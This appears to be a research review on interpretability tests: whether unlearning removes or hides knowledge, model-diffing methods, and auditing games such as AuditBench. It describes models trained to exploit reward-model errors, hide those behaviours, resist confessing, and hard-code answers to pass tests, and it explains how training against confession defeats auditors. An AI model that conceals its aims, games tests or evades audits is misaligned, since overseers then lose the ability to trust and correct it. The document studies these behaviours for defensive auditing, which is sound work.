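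The result was different for invented people's birth years, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate was under 35 per cent. Guessing alone gives at least 25 per cent, so very little of the knowledge had come back. Knowledge added by brief fine-tuning may be stored more superficially and be easier to delete. If so, tests on newly taught facts make unlearning look more effective than it is.

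Deeb and Roger also tried their test on a model that they knew contained hidden knowledge. They taught it birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and trained the second half to suppress the answers, so the facts had to be intact. Accuracy on the birth years fell to 35 per cent, and retraining soon brought it back to 83.

A failure to recover anything is weaker evidence that the knowledge was removed, because unlearning might hide each fact in a different part of the network. Training on some facts would then not recover the rest. The test also needs independent facts, which rules out skills such as programming, where learning one part helps with the next.

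*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues more generally against drawing strong conclusions from current tests, and *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) shows how easily a badly chosen attack can mislead. The second paper uses TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, which allows a comparison with a model that never saw the forgotten material. Retraining with one standard algorithm recovered nothing from any model, while retraining with another ruined them all. Surviving such attacks therefore doesn't show that unlearning worked, and a researcher who tried only one of them would not know this.

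### Better methods, and a look inside

Since then, researchers have tried to make unlearning withstand retraining. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) proposes training a second model to imitate the outputs of the unlearned one. Knowledge that the first model retains but doesn't show should be less likely to transfer. The paper also suggests that some methods do badly on WMDP because the public texts to forget and to retain differ in many superficial ways. A method may learn to tell them apart by style and then fail on the exam questions. To remove this spurious cue, the researchers rewrote both sets as questions and answers.

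*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes a more robust unlearning method but still describes a lack of robustness as the critical problem. Fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can accidentally undo unlearning, for reasons that remain poorly understood.

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap examined the neurons of publicly available models after unlearning on WMDP's cybersecurity material. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

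Some of the evidence comes from comparing the probabilities a model gave to the full text of each answer, instead of asking it for a letter. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news article on the study, reports that 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they could answer before. A model without the knowledge would do so about a quarter of the time, or somewhat more if the wording gives the answer away. This test requires access to a model's probabilities but no interpretation of its neurons.

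In several models, restoring a few dozen neurons to their earlier state brought back some of the missing answers. The companion study had found that erasing a single fact usually meant removing 44 or more neurons, so a few dozen are unlikely to have stored many answers. Some methods seemed to disrupt the model's computation whenever it read about cybersecurity, much as a backdoor responds to its trigger. Others let the model compute an answer and then suppressed it in the last layers. In both cases the concealment was a side effect of training, with no sign that the models were deliberately withholding answers.

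This is good evidence that knowledge was hidden in the models where the answers came back, but not that the other nine models had lost theirs. Needing an original model for comparison is less of a problem here than with backdoors, because a developer who has just done the unlearning still has the original.

Whether hiding knowledge counts as failure depends on who has access to the weights. If a company keeps the weights to itself, suppression that no prompt can undo might be enough, and Deeb and Roger acknowledge that removal is a stronger condition than safety requires. Suppression might even be preferable for knowledge with good uses. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the goal of limiting access to such knowledge while letting trusted users keep it. Suppression offers little protection if anyone can download and fine-tune the weights.

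### Doing the unlearning and checking it

Unlearning is not a promising task for showing the value of interpretability, because ordinary training needs only text to forget, text to keep and a score to improve, and the developer has all three. Methods that edit weights through interpretable features may still prove better, but they have to outperform strong training methods on a task that suits training well.

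Checking whether the removal worked is a more promising task. Nobody can label whether a real model's weights contain a fact, and the model's answers are unreliable evidence because training has just changed them. Retraining is still a strong baseline, since it requires no understanding of the model and has repeatedly exposed hidden knowledge. An interpretability method should be compared with retraining and with simply ranking answer texts. It could be useful where retraining is weak, on skills or on facts hidden one by one.

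Researchers already have what they need to make such a comparison. They could mix models that never learned a set of facts with models built to hide them, match the two groups' test scores, and ask investigators to tell them apart. The researchers would know for certain which models had learned the facts. But the facts would probably have to come from fine-tuning, and the birth-year experiment suggests that facts learned this way behave differently from those learned in a model's original training.

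## Finding what fine-tuning changed

In the image competition, both entries that found all four trojans compared the suspect network with a clean one, and Shone and Dunlap compared unlearned models with their originals. Model diffing makes this comparison a task of its own. An investigator gets two models, typically a fine-tuned model and its base model, and tries to identify how they differ.

This task models a problem that developers already face. A company can check whether a new version of its chatbot learned what it was meant to learn, but the tests cover only the changes that someone thought to test for, so they could easily miss something like emergent misalignment. Researchers recreate this situation with model organisms and check answers against the fine-tuning data.

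### Five ways to compare models

| Method | What the investigator compares | Access to the two models |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model comparison | Their answers to the same prompts | Answers only |
| SAE comparison | How often each SAE feature is active on their answers | Answers only, if a third model reads them |
| Crosscoder | Their activations, described with one shared dictionary | Activations |
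| Activation differences | Their average activations on the same text | Activations |
| Token-score differences | The scores they give each possible next token | Token scores |

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares the first two methods. The researchers sent the same 1,000 prompts, from real chatbot conversations, to both models. In the language-model method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. A program groups similar differences, and the language model sums up each group as a hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers". The researchers discarded a group if fewer than 65 per cent of its differences pointed to the same model.

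In the SAE method, a separate "reader" model processes both sets of answers. The researchers select the SAE features that are active more often on one set than on the other, and a language model turns these into hypotheses. Because the features come from the reader, they describe the text that the two models wrote and give no information about how the models computed it.

A crosscoder is a kind of SAE trained on two models at once. It computes a single list of feature activations z for a piece of text, then reconstructs each model's activations with that model's own version of the dictionary:

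x̂(base) = W(base) z

x̂(tuned) = W(tuned) z

Every feature therefore has two directions, one per model, and their lengths indicate which model the feature belongs to:

r = ‖d(tuned)‖ / (‖d(base)‖ + ‖d(tuned)‖)

A value near 0.5 means both models have the feature, and a value near 1 means it is mostly in the fine-tuned model. Barez and colleagues warn that such results can be misleading. Early crosscoders could wrongly label a feature as new. Fine-tuning can also rotate the direction that represents a concept, and current dictionary methods cannot distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. Even if a feature for "confessing previous faults" appears only in the fine-tuned model, the model may not use it.

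### Traces on unrelated text

The activation method needs no dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) applied it to 33 model organisms with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned a false claim from invented documents, such as wrong advice on baking cakes. Six were trained on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Another six were trained to keep a word secret in a guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers.

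The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 passages of random web text. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference in activations h halfway through the network:

δ = average of [h(tuned) − h(base)]

They interpreted δ in three ways. The logit lens feeds it straight into the model's last step, which turns activations into scores for the next token. Patchscope inserts it into a prompt that gets the model to repeat a word, and records which words come out. They also used δ as a steering vector while the model answered unrelated questions. For one of the cake models, Patchscope produced "culinary", and when steered, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with a text on cake baking.

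To measure how much this helped an investigator, Minder and colleagues gave the results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to describe the training. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. Another model graded the description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant roughly that the agent had found the general topic, while higher grades required details such as the specific false facts.

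| What the agent had | Grade 2 or better | Grade 4 or better |
|---|---|---|
| Activation results, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Activation results, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| No activation results, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

A weaker agent did even better with the activation results, reaching grade 2 on 97 per cent of the models, but it reached that grade on only 12 per cent with 50 prompts and no activation results. This suggests that interpreting the traces takes little skill.

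### Overfitting as the cause

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by representing cakes no matter what it is reading. Training doesn't penalise this, because the model never sees a text on another subject.

To test the idea, they removed the trace by replacing the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the corresponding part from the base model. Prediction error rose on the fine-tuning documents in all three models they tried. On ordinary web text, it fell in two of them, as it should if the trace helps only with the training data. It rose slightly in the third, a small Gemma, but it also rose when they replaced activations along other directions, so that result is hard to interpret.

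The overfitting explanation also predicts that more varied training data should weaken the trace. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 invented documents and mixed in ordinary web text. Adding one web text for every ten documents reduced the traces considerably, and with equal numbers of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The false beliefs also weakened, most in a small Llama model and much less in the other two. Substantial traces remained when they used Casademunt and colleagues' concept ablation method to block the trace directions during training.

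In models trained on harmful advice, adding ordinary conversations to the training data shrank the traces but left the models misaligned. The agent still did better with the traces than with 50 prompts. Mixing in ordinary data therefore makes this task more difficult, but not always enough to make it a hard test.

These results make narrowly trained models doubtful test subjects. Minder and colleagues looked for similar traces of the ordinary training that turns a base model into a chatbot, and found few or none. They also compared narrowly trained chatbots with their original base models. That comparison also included all the effects of chat training, but the agent still identified the narrow topic about as well. A method could therefore score well on these models by picking up a topic that is active everywhere, then fail on a model trained on thousands of topics. Anthropic's researchers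 had raised a similar worry about their sleeper agents, and these results are direct evidence that the way researchers build such test models makes them easy to interpret.

But some realistic fine-tuning is narrow. Three models that other researchers had adapted to biomedical, food or remote-sensing images had faint traces, and the agent could sometimes identify the subject. The method might also be useful as it is to a company that lets customers fine-tune its models on their own data, since a malicious customer could well use a small, uniform dataset.

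### Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, tried to make crosscoders work on narrow fine-tuning. A crosscoder can use only a limited number of features at a time, and training favours those that reduce reconstruction error the most. A narrow change affects few activations, so features common to both models take nearly all the places. Kassem and colleagues added a second error term for the difference between the models:

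L = ‖[x(tuned) − x(base)] − [W(tuned) − W(base)] z‖²

They reserved 20 per cent of the dictionary for shared features and allowed only the rest to reduce this term. They also trained on the two models' answers to random prompts, because the effects of fine-tuning should appear in those answers.

For each of ten model organisms, they examined the three features with the most lopsided lengths. They counted a success if steering with a feature changed the model's behaviour as expected and the texts that most strongly activated the feature matched the training. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, compared with six for the best of the older crosscoder designs and four or five for the others. The people judging the features knew what each model had learned, which may have made them generous, though presumably to all the designs.

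A blind comparison with activation differences was less favourable to the crosscoder. A grader that had not been told the topic saw each feature's top texts and two steered answers. The crosscoder's grades were about as good as the best published results for activation differences on false facts and harmful advice, equal on the guessing game, and worse on the model that loved cats. Training a crosscoder on about 200 million tokens did not identify the topic better than subtracting two averages. Kassem and colleagues point out that their method identifies the topic without an agent questioning the model. In the models trained on harmful advice, the crosscoder also found one feature that controlled the harmful advice and another that controlled refusals. Steering with the first made even the base model give harmful answers.

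A method designed to find small differences might also find some that don't exist. To check, Kassem and colleagues trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of a Llama model. The features that weren't reserved as shared had almost equal lengths in the two copies, with ratios between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal. None of the features passed the steering test. Identical models are an easy test, though, because they have identical activations on the same text. A harder test would compare a model with a copy fine-tuned on varied, harmless data, which would have real differences but no striking behaviour to find. The paper also reports a false-positive rate of zero across the ten organisms, but it counts a failure to find a working feature as a false positive, when this is usually called a miss.

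By default, the training text included each organism's own fine-tuning data, which an investigator would not have. Kassem and colleagues repeated the experiment without this data in two settings and found much the same features.

### Diff Mining

*Diff Mining* uses the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. Suppose a model trained on cake documents reads a sentence about football. "Cake" is still a very unlikely next word, so it won't appear in the output, but its score may have risen. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for such increases. For a token v after a text x, the change is

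Δ(v, x) = score(tuned) − score(base)

At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 web texts, the method lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most. It then returns the tokens that appear most often in these lists.

The researchers compared Diff Mining with activation differences on models trained on the cake documents mixed with various amounts of web text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio, including two web texts per document, and an agent given those tokens received higher grades. This shows that the task can be made harder without becoming impossible. It is weaker evidence that Diff Mining is the better method, because all the models were versions of one small Qwen model trained on the same false claims. The researchers also interpreted the activation differences using only the logit lens, which Minder and colleagues had found less informative than Patchscope.

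Kocher and colleagues also tried a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to have 52 odd habits and conceal them. The top tokens were related to at least a third of the habits. For example, "chocolate" fits a habit of adding chocolate to recipes, and "Kotlin" fits a habit of avoiding a certain construction in that programming language. Kocher and colleagues had the list of habits when they made these matches. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" would have a useful lead, but would still have to discover that the model adds it to recipes.

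The results also depended on the choice of text. Color words, which correspond to a habit in Spanish answers, ranked at the top when the models processed multilingual text, as did "odds" when they processed math problems. An auditor doesn't know in advance which text will reveal a habit, so a single run on web text can easily miss some.

### Accuracy and frequency

A grader can mark a guess about cakes right or wrong because the training had one topic. It is harder to score a method that returns 40 differences, most of which nobody planted. Kempf and colleagues test each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. For each prompt, a language model acting as judge sees both answers without knowing which model wrote which. It decides which answer shows the behaviour more strongly, or that neither does. If n is the number of prompts, then

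frequency = (prompts where the judge picks either model) / n

accuracy = (prompts where the judge picks the predicted model) / (prompts where the judge picks either model)

Earlier work had used a single score, the share of prompts where the judge picks the predicted model minus the share where it picks the other one. This equals frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). Suppose one hypothesis applies to 50 of the 500 prompts (10 per cent frequency) and is right every time (100 per cent accuracy). Its combined score is 50/500, or 0.1. A second hypothesis applies to all 500 prompts (100 per cent frequency) but is right on only 275 (55 per cent accuracy), a little better than a coin toss. Its combined score is (275 − 225)/500, which is also 0.1. Only by measuring frequency and accuracy separately can we tell that the first hypothesis describes a rare but dependable difference, while the second describes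 hardly any difference.

Kempf and colleagues made three comparisons. The first used a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both methods revealed that it gave harmful advice. The table shows some of the hypotheses, with combined scores calculated from the formula. "Interest" is the average rating from three language models, on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Hypothesis about the fine-tuned model | Method | Accuracy | Frequency | Combined score | Interest |
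|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Language model | 100% | 3.4% | 0.03 | 2.67 |
| Gives much shorter answers | Language model | 94.2% | 82.6% | 0.73 | 1.67 |
| Often makes up facts | Language model | 71.3% | 39.1% | 0.17 | 3.33 |
| Gives potentially harmful advice, often as an overconfident simple solution | SAE | 96.5% | 17.2% | 0.16 | 4.33 |

The harmful advice was the change the researchers had planted and the one a safety team would most want to hear about. Yet the first hypothesis, which describes it, has a combined score less than a twentieth of the score for shorter answers. It applied to only 17 of the 500 prompts (3.4 per cent). Getting all 17 right by guessing would be extremely unlikely, but a hypothesis with a true accuracy of 84 per cent would do it about one time in 20, so the perfect score is an imprecise estimate of accuracy. The frequency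 is low partly because most everyday requests give a model little opportunity to recommend a reckless investment. It also depends on wording, since the SAE method's broader description of much the same behaviour applied five times as often. The ratings of interest vary with wording too. The SAE method's description of the harmful advice got the highest rating in the table, while the language-model method's description got a lower rating than made-up facts.

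The second comparison used a Gemma model trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Both methods reported that the model's answers were shorter and less detailed, and the language-model method also reported that the model made up facts more often. These were real effects of the fine-tuning, and each method's hypotheses were more than 87 per cent accurate on average. Both methods therefore scored well even though neither detected the assumption about the user, which was the one difference the researchers had deliberately introduced.

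Kempf and colleagues investigated why. The model did assume the user was a woman when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts seemed likely to bring out this assumption. They collected 200 answers to each of the 57 from both models. Fewer than 7 per cent of either model's answers assumed the user was a woman, with no significant difference between the models. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts gave the same result. The judge was also inconsistent, treating "especially for women" as an assumption about the user in one travel guide and as general advice in another. A method that compares answers cannot find a difference that doesn't appear in them. Kempf and colleagues think that someone with access to the model's internals could plausibly have found it, but they studied only methods that use outputs.

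The third comparison was between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a stable release and a later preview. Nobody had planted a difference between them, but some of the hypotheses were easy to check. Both methods produced the hypothesis that the preview used more tables, and when the researchers counted, the share of answers with a table had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent. The language-model method's hypothesis was about tables used to organise information, whereas the SAE method's was about more frequent use of the pipe and hyphen characters that produce them. The researchers also looked for the tokens on which the two versions' predictions differed most, and these mainly reflected formatting habits. Token differences were much more informative in models trained on cake documents, which is another reason to doubt that results on narrow organisms apply to real releases.

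Across the three comparisons, the two methods had similar accuracy and frequency, and the language-model method usually gave more general descriptions. There seems to be little reason to prefer the SAE for describing visible behaviour. But Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cover only the differences a method reports, not the ones it misses, because nobody has a complete list of differences.

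### An incomplete answer key

The training data supply ground truth only for the intended change, but fine-tuning nearly always changes other things too. The Qwen model's answers shrank from an average of 496 tokens to 68, and some of the cake models gave higher scores to pornographic words after Kocher and colleagues' collaborators had mixed in web text. An investigator who reports such an effect is right, but a grader who knows only the intended topic would mark the report wrong or ignore it. Researchers can measure how often a method finds the planted change, but to measure false alarms they need to check each additional claim separately, as Kempf and colleagues did by counting tables.

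Another way to score an account of a difference is to try to reproduce the difference from it. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) did this for the training that produces reasoning models, in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They let the base model write the answer, but wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, they used the reasoning model's activations to choose a type of reasoning step, such as checking a result, and steered the base model towards it. This hybrid recovered about 76 per cent of the gap in mathematics scores when the reasoning model had been trained by reinforcement (reward for good answers), but only 11 per cent when it had been trained to imitate another model's solutions. The test needs no planted answer, but it covers only changes that affect the mathematics score, so it would miss a new habit of flattering the user.

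A test should also give methods the same access to the earlier model that they would have in the safety use. A developer checking its own training run has both versions and can use any of the five methods. An outside tester may be able to query two releases but not see their activations. Only the methods that compare answers are realistic then, and those missed the assumption about women. The earlier version doesn't have to be the immediate predecessor. Minder and colleagues could still identify the topic when the comparison spanned all the chat training, though only for narrow organisms. But the earlier version must predate the behaviour in question. If a model acquired an unwanted aim before the developer saved that version, both versions have the aim, and even a perfect list of their differences would omit it.

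## Finding hidden behaviours in a model

In model diffing, an investigator compares a model with an earlier version of it. But an auditor may have only one model and no idea what, if anything, is wrong with it. Researchers recreate this situation in auditing games, in which auditors look for a behaviour or aim that someone else has trained a model to have and conceal.

### The 2025 auditing game

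Marks, Treutlein and colleagues introduced the format in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model had dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, asking for tips and naming Python variables in a style that Python programmers avoid. All the habits had one cause. The model had learned about certain known errors in reward models, which predict how highly people would rate an answer and supply the scores developers use to train chatbots. It did whatever it believed would exploit those errors, even if users would not like the result. To win, an auditor had to discover this motive.

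*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, describes how the model acquired the motive. The developers first trained the model on text that included documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, from a harmless liking for chocolate in recipes to a dangerous reluctance to recommend seeing a doctor. The developers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

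Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective using a mixture of SAEs, searches of the training data and behavioural attacks. The fourth team could only query the model, and it failed. This comparison doesn't show how much access to the weights helped, because the fourth team also lacked the training data.

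Google DeepMind's team gives this game as an example of a proxy task that is about understanding. The habits alone do not reveal their cause, since a model trained on 47 unrelated habits could behave the same way. In *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects*, Marks says that researchers can use interpretability to tell the two cases apart. When the model shows one of its habits, it also represents the concept of reward-model bias, and that representation affects what it does. The game therefore resembles the safety problem of distinguishing two models that behave alike for different reasons.

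### Reading the answer in the training data

One objection is that the Oxford documents contain the answer, so someone can find it by searching the training data for "reward model" without learning anything about the model's computation.

Later experiments with AI agents support the objection. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes an investigator agent that played the same game with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools. It won 13 per cent of the time and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds passages by meaning, were key to winning.

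The two kinds of tool may have done much the same job. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents could win with an SAE trained on the model's own training data, but failed with one trained on text that did not include the Oxford documents. They suggest that the first SAE may be little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. A developer auditing its own model has the training data and should search it. But a real hidden aim might come from a few documents that nobody would think to look for, or from no particular documents, and the search would then find nothing.

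Marks also acknowledges that his team did not show that interpretability was the most effective way to win, and that some behavioural techniques worked well too. In one technique they introduced, the model writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. Training a model to keep a secret as the assistant may not stop it from mentioning the secret when it writes as someone else. The game has a clear right answer, but a win is only weak evidence that a white-box method was needed.

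### How AuditBench works

Human auditors cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer, and success on one model may depend on that model's peculiarities. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems in *AuditBench* by building 56 models and having an AI agent audit each one many times. Every model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, appear only in particular circumstances.

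The procedure has four steps:

1. **Implanting the behaviour.** Half the models train on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half train on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour.
2. **Training against confession.** An automated interrogator tries to make a model admit its behaviour, and another model rewrites the admissions to remove them. In supervised training, the audited model learns to imitate the rewritten answers. In Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), it also learns to avoid the original confessions.
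3. **Investigation.** An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, questions the audited model until it has written 25,000 tokens. It then submits up to ten guesses.
4. **Grading.** Another language model compares the guesses with the planted behaviour. The agent wins if any of them captures it.

There are 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess to it. The agent audits each model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 audits per set.

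The second step was necessary because many models confessed. On prompts designed to extract a confession, models trained on documents confessed about 51 per cent of the time and models trained on conversations about 9 per cent. The difference makes sense, since only the first group had read descriptions of their own behaviour. Both kinds of training against confession made it much rarer, and KTO was more effective.

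Errors in building such models can also affect the test. Sheshadri and colleagues found that about 11 per cent of their original KTO training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. Many of the resulting models finished an answer and then invented the user's reply. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments, so the results below differ slightly from those first published in March 2026.

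### Which tools helped

The agent could always chat with the model and change its instructions. In 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had one extra tool, such as one of these black-box tools:

- Prefilling lets the agent write the first words of the model's answer.
- User sampling makes the model write a user's message.
- Text completion has the model continue a piece of text with no chat format at all.

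Each of the three had a manual and an automated version. In the automated version, a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts, ran them and gave the agent the results. The table shows how often the agent won with these and two other tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Manual prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
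| Automated user sampling | 53.2% |
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, a separate auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The 58.0 per cent is an average of very different results. On models trained on documents, automated text completion succeeded 86.6 per cent of the time after supervised training against confession and 82.6 per cent after KTO. Since the four groups of models are the same size, its success rate on models trained on conversations must have averaged about 31 per cent.

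This is probably because text completion makes the model continue a document, and these models had been trained on 40,000 documents about their own behaviour. The agent was in effect searching the training data again, this time through the model's memory of it. Microsoft's backdoor scanner also relies on models leaking their training data. User sampling can expose training data too. The model that favours Anthropic researchers had been trained on conversations with them, so when it wrote a user's message, the user often claimed to work at Anthropic. This alerted the agent, which found the behaviour in 14 of 16 audits of the version trained on conversations. None of the white-box tools helped with that behaviour.

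The five white-box tools were two steering vectors, an SAE, the logit lens and an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. One steering vector was built from honest and dishonest answers, and the other from prefilled openings that tend to draw out confessions. The next table compares the five tools' average success rate with that of ordinary chat.

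| Training that implanted the behaviour | Training against confession | White-box tools compared with ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised | 46.9% against 40.2% |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | Supervised | Less than 1 point apart |
| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 points lower |

The averages hide differences between the tools. On the first group of models, honesty steering did 11 points worse than ordinary chat, while the other four tools averaged about 51 per cent. The activation oracle and the prefill steering vector were the most useful, and the SAE and the logit lens added little on any group. The small losses on the KTO models are less certain, because ordinary chat had 224 audits in each group, which gives its success rate a standard error of up to about 3 points.

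Tuning may also have favoured the first group. Sheshadri and colleagues chose their tools' settings using 12 of the models, all with supervised training against confession, and those settings may not suit the KTO models. But even where the white-box tools did best, they were far behind automated text completion.

The models trained on conversations and then with KTO were the hardest to audit. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded on 22.2 per cent of attempts. Nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

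### Why useful evidence may not help an agent

Some tools produced good evidence when tested without the agent but did little to help it in the audits. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each tool separately by running it on a fixed set of prompts and asking a language model whether the output pointed to the hidden behaviour. They call the difference between these results and the audit results the tool-to-agent gap, and they found three reasons for it.

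The simplest explanation is that agents didn't use their tools enough. In two thirds of the audits where manual text completion was available, the agent never tried it. Agents given prefilling often made the model begin its response with words it would probably have written anyway, which defeats the purpose. Automation helped because it did not rely on the agent to choose good prompts or keep trying.

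A noisy tool can also draw an agent away from a better approach. Agents that read the Petri transcripts asked the model about a third as many questions as agents with only chat, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation. With Petri, the number of audits in which agents found a bias about animal welfare fell from 60 of 64 to 37, but the number in which they found a tendency to agree with users who are wrong rose from 17 to 41. Honesty steering caused a worse problem because it often made models report faults they did not have, and agents wasted time investigating them.

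The third reason is that an agent can have the right evidence but fail to interpret it correctly. One model passed impossible programming tests by hard-coding the expected answers. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a good clue, but agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for hard-coding. In another case, the Petri summaries described a model becoming steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, and agents reported this as flattery.

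Testing only a tool's output can therefore make the tool look better than it is, particularly when the judge already knows the answer. In one of the tests, the judge read a description of the hidden behaviour before deciding whether the output was a useful clue. Someone who knows about the hard-coding would see "competitive programming formats" as an excellent clue.

Agents did sometimes make good use of a white-box clue. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. One version had been trained on documents and given supervised training against confessing. The agent discovered the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits of this version with ordinary chat, and in 8 with the SAE, which showed features related to AI governance. But it succeeded in 14 with the activation oracle, and in 15 with either automated prefilling or text completion, so even here the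 SAE was not the best choice.

### Natural-language autoencoders

An SAE gives an agent a list of features to interpret. The natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, describes an activation in ordinary sentences. It consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes an activation h and writes a description z. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average of

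‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

A good description should allow an accurate reconstruction. Accuracy here is the fraction of variance explained, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. The NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula does not require a description to be true or even readable. To make the descriptions readable, the researchers first train both models on summaries of text. The descriptions might still be uninformative, since low reconstruction error did not guarantee that SAEs had found the right features. The researchers therefore tested NLAs on the 2025 auditing game, using a version of the model based on Claude Haiku 3.5.

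They trained the NLA and an SAE only on generic text, without the Oxford documents. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model with different combinations of tools. They chose Sonnet 4.6 because it did not know about the original game, which matters for any test that has been described in public. Anthropic reports in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that agents with an NLA and no access to training data found the hidden motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Without an NLA, they found it less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. (The earlier agent's 13 per cent is not comparable, because it was a different agent and had other tools.)

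In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the NLA to the answer and found a description that mentioned "known reward model biases". The SAE had features for particular habits, including chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

NLAs also helped agents that could search all the training data, but not agents that could search only the text from the model's initial training, where the Oxford documents were. Those agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. Agents with access to all the data did worse because they mostly looked in the data from later training, where they expected the problem to be.

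The result without training data is the best evidence so far that an auditor with a white-box tool can win this game without the search. It still depends on advantages that an ordinary auditor might not have. The researchers applied the NLA at a layer where earlier work had already found a representation of reward-model bias. The output of an NLA at a later layer mentioned some of the habits but not the motive. Someone who did not know the answer would have had to try several layers, which takes considerable resources.

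The other advantage is that the verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model, so it had also been trained on the Oxford documents. It might mention reward models because of what it learned from them and not because of what is in the activation. In that case, the NLA would be closer to questioning a copy of the model than to reading its activations. The failure at the later layer counts against this explanation, since a verbaliser that relied only on what it had learned should mention reward models at any layer. A further check would be to give the verbaliser activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 that had never been trained on the documents, and see whether it still described those activations as signs of reward-model bias.

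### Invented explanations

NLA descriptions can contain fabricated claims. While the model was writing a rhyme about a rabbit, one description included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked descriptions against the passages the model had been reading. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details. For instance, a description might correctly identify the topic as Korean history but name a source that the text did not mention. Claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

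The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, although reconstruction kept improving. On average, removing a true claim from a description damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but this is not a reliable way to check a single claim.

These checks work because anyone can compare a claim about the text with the text. Claims about what the model is thinking, which are the ones an auditor cares about, can't be checked this way. The researchers in the auditing game knew that the description "known reward model biases" was correct, but in a real audit an equally fluent description could be made up. Anthropic therefore recommends looking for themes and confirming them by other methods. An agent that doesn't confirm them can lose a lot of time, as the false confessions produced by honesty steering show.

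### What a win measures

The success rate in an auditing game depends on the agent and the grader as well as the tool. In the 2025 game, pooling the findings of many agents tripled the success rate with the same kinds of tools. In AuditBench, automating text completion raised the success rate from about 35 to 58 per cent, although both versions do the same thing to the model. A better agent might have written varied prompts itself, without the automation. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the choice between manual and automated tools may matter less as agents improve, so a ranking of tools with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent may not hold for a stronger one.

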